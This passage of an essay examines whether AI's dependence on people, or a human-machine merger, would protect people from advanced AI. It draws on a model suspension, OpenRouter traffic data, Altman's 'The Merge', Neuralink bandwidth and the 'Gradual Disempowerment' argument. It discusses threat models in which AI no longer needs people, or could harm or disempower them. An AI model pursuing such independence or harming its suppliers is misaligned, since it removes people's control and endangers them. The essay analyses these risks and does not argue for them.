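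Other users seem to have found substitutes too. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) looked at traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of the release to 17.6% two weeks later, while total traffic grew. The Chinese company Z.ai launched its cheap GLM-5.2 model during the suspension, and its share rose from nothing to 6.7%. Some GLM-5.2 users would probably have tried a cheap new model even without the suspension.

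When Fable 5 came back, only 27% of the requests in Hua's first group named it. Price may have mattered as much as habit. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that Anthropic capped the model's use and planned to charge for it separately.

The episode is good evidence that these users didn't depend on one particular model, but they may still have depended on AI in general, just as a town that copes when one petrol station closes might not cope without petrol. Hua cites a study of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT that found no overall change in experienced developers' output, though people relied on AI much less at the time.

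The suspension also showed that a government can still withdraw a leading model within hours. That gives people some protection, but the protection came from law and control over a company, not from the model's dependence on its users. The suspension went smoothly partly because people could switch to other AI. Withdrawing all AI at once would be much harder, and it would get harder as people lost the ability to work without it.

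### The case that the link protects people

Today's AI depends completely on people, who mine the metals, make the chips, build the power stations and repair the data centres. A machine that killed or enslaved its suppliers would soon stop running. AI also needs people's consent, since governments license power lines and companies decide which models to run. A machine that understood this would have good reason to keep people alive and reasonably content.

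Merging goes further than dependence, because it is supposed to remove the two sides. Sam Altman argued in a 2017 essay, *The Merge*, that two species that both want to dominate will come into conflict, so people should want "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". He thought a merger was probably the best outcome. He also thought it had begun, since phones already directed what people did and social media feeds influenced how they felt. He said it could involve electrodes in the brain or a close friendship with a chatbot. Musk has described Neuralink's long-term aim as symbiosis with AI. Altman co-founded a rival, Merge Labs, which OpenAI backed when it launched in January 2026.

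If a machine's thinking took place partly in people's heads, it couldn't get rid of those people without losing part of its own mind. People who had merged with the machine might also understand its plans from the inside and notice early if something was wrong.

Present implants are far from letting people and computers think together. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, compares how fast each can communicate. A person talking or reading manages roughly 100 bits a second, and a computer manages about a billion, or ten million times as many. Neuralink's first patient reached about 8 bits a second moving a cursor by thought, while the company's engineers managed about 10 with a mouse. This was a great help to a paralysed man, but it is slower than speech. Even with an implant a thousand times faster than speech, people would be ten thousand times slower than the computer, which would do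 better to think without them than to wait for their half of every thought.

Lawrence also sees a problem at the other extreme, where a being could share everything it computed. It would arguably no longer be distinct from whoever it shared with, and might become "merely a sensor". If a person and a machine merged completely, that might prevent conflict between them, because there would be no separate person left to object.

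The main gap in Altman's argument for merging is that joining people and machines together doesn't make them care about one another. He wants a team whose members do care, but such a team would need the benevolence that merging was supposed to make unnecessary. And if only a few people merged, they and their machines might cooperate at everyone else's expense.

### When only one side needs the other

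Gawdat hopes that machines will come to love people as children love their parents, but in an interview with Thought Economics he called it "wishful thinking" to expect machines smarter than people to stay connected to them. He said a biological partner is a burden because of its illnesses. He added that a machine that did want a body might prefer a great ape's, because apes are stronger and the difference between human and ape intelligence would look trivial to it. The ape example is not a serious forecast, but his doubt is reasonable, since a machine that no longer needed a slow and fragile partner would need some other reason to keep one.

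The machines' dependence on people for power and parts could end in the same way. Anthropic thinks robotics might quickly follow AI that can improve itself. Robots able to run mines, chip factories and power stations would take away most of people's current bargaining power.

People also cannot easily withhold their consent together. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that a developer who secretly carried on could take the lead. This is another social dilemma, and suppliers of chips or electricity face it too, because any supplier that refuses to sell loses business to a competitor.

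Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control without any machine rebelling. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and create.
2. That need gives people influence even where they have no vote, because they can strike, leave or refuse to fight.
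3. AI could come to do this work better and more cheaply, and competition would push companies and governments to use it.
4. Institutions would then have less reason to serve people, and people would have less power to make them.
5. Losses in one area would spread to others, for example when companies that no longer needed workers used their wealth to influence the laws.

Most worryingly, this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. A machine that helped a company cut costs, as instructed, would help it replace its workers. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that depend on oil revenue. Their governments don't need citizens to be productive, and are often less accountable to them.

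Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's work and spending. A general strike would threaten most of its budget, so it would have to listen to the strikers. If AI companies came to supply 90% of the revenue, the same strike would threaten at most 10%, and the government might outlast it. The strikers might also depend on the government for their whole income. The two sides would be more closely linked than before, but the people would have less power.

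Institutions already serve many people who produce nothing. Governments pay pensions to the retired and teach children who won't pay tax for years. Laws and voting rights can outlast the conditions that produced them, and people who owned shares in the machines would still have an income. These are good reasons to doubt that the loss of protection would be quick or certain. But working people pay for pensions knowing that they will grow old, and the retired can vote. Neither that expectation nor the vote would protect people if most voters had lost their economic power at the same time and those who controlled the machines never expected to be in that position.

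Individual AI systems might also help people defend themselves by warning them that they are losing influence and helping them organize. The systems' builders or owners would have to allow this, and people would have to act on the warning while they could still exert pressure by refusing to work or buy. The evidence so far suggests there is time. Chen and Stratton found that the productivity gains from AI coding tools had not fully translated into changes in employment, and the leading companies still need people to decide what is worth doing.
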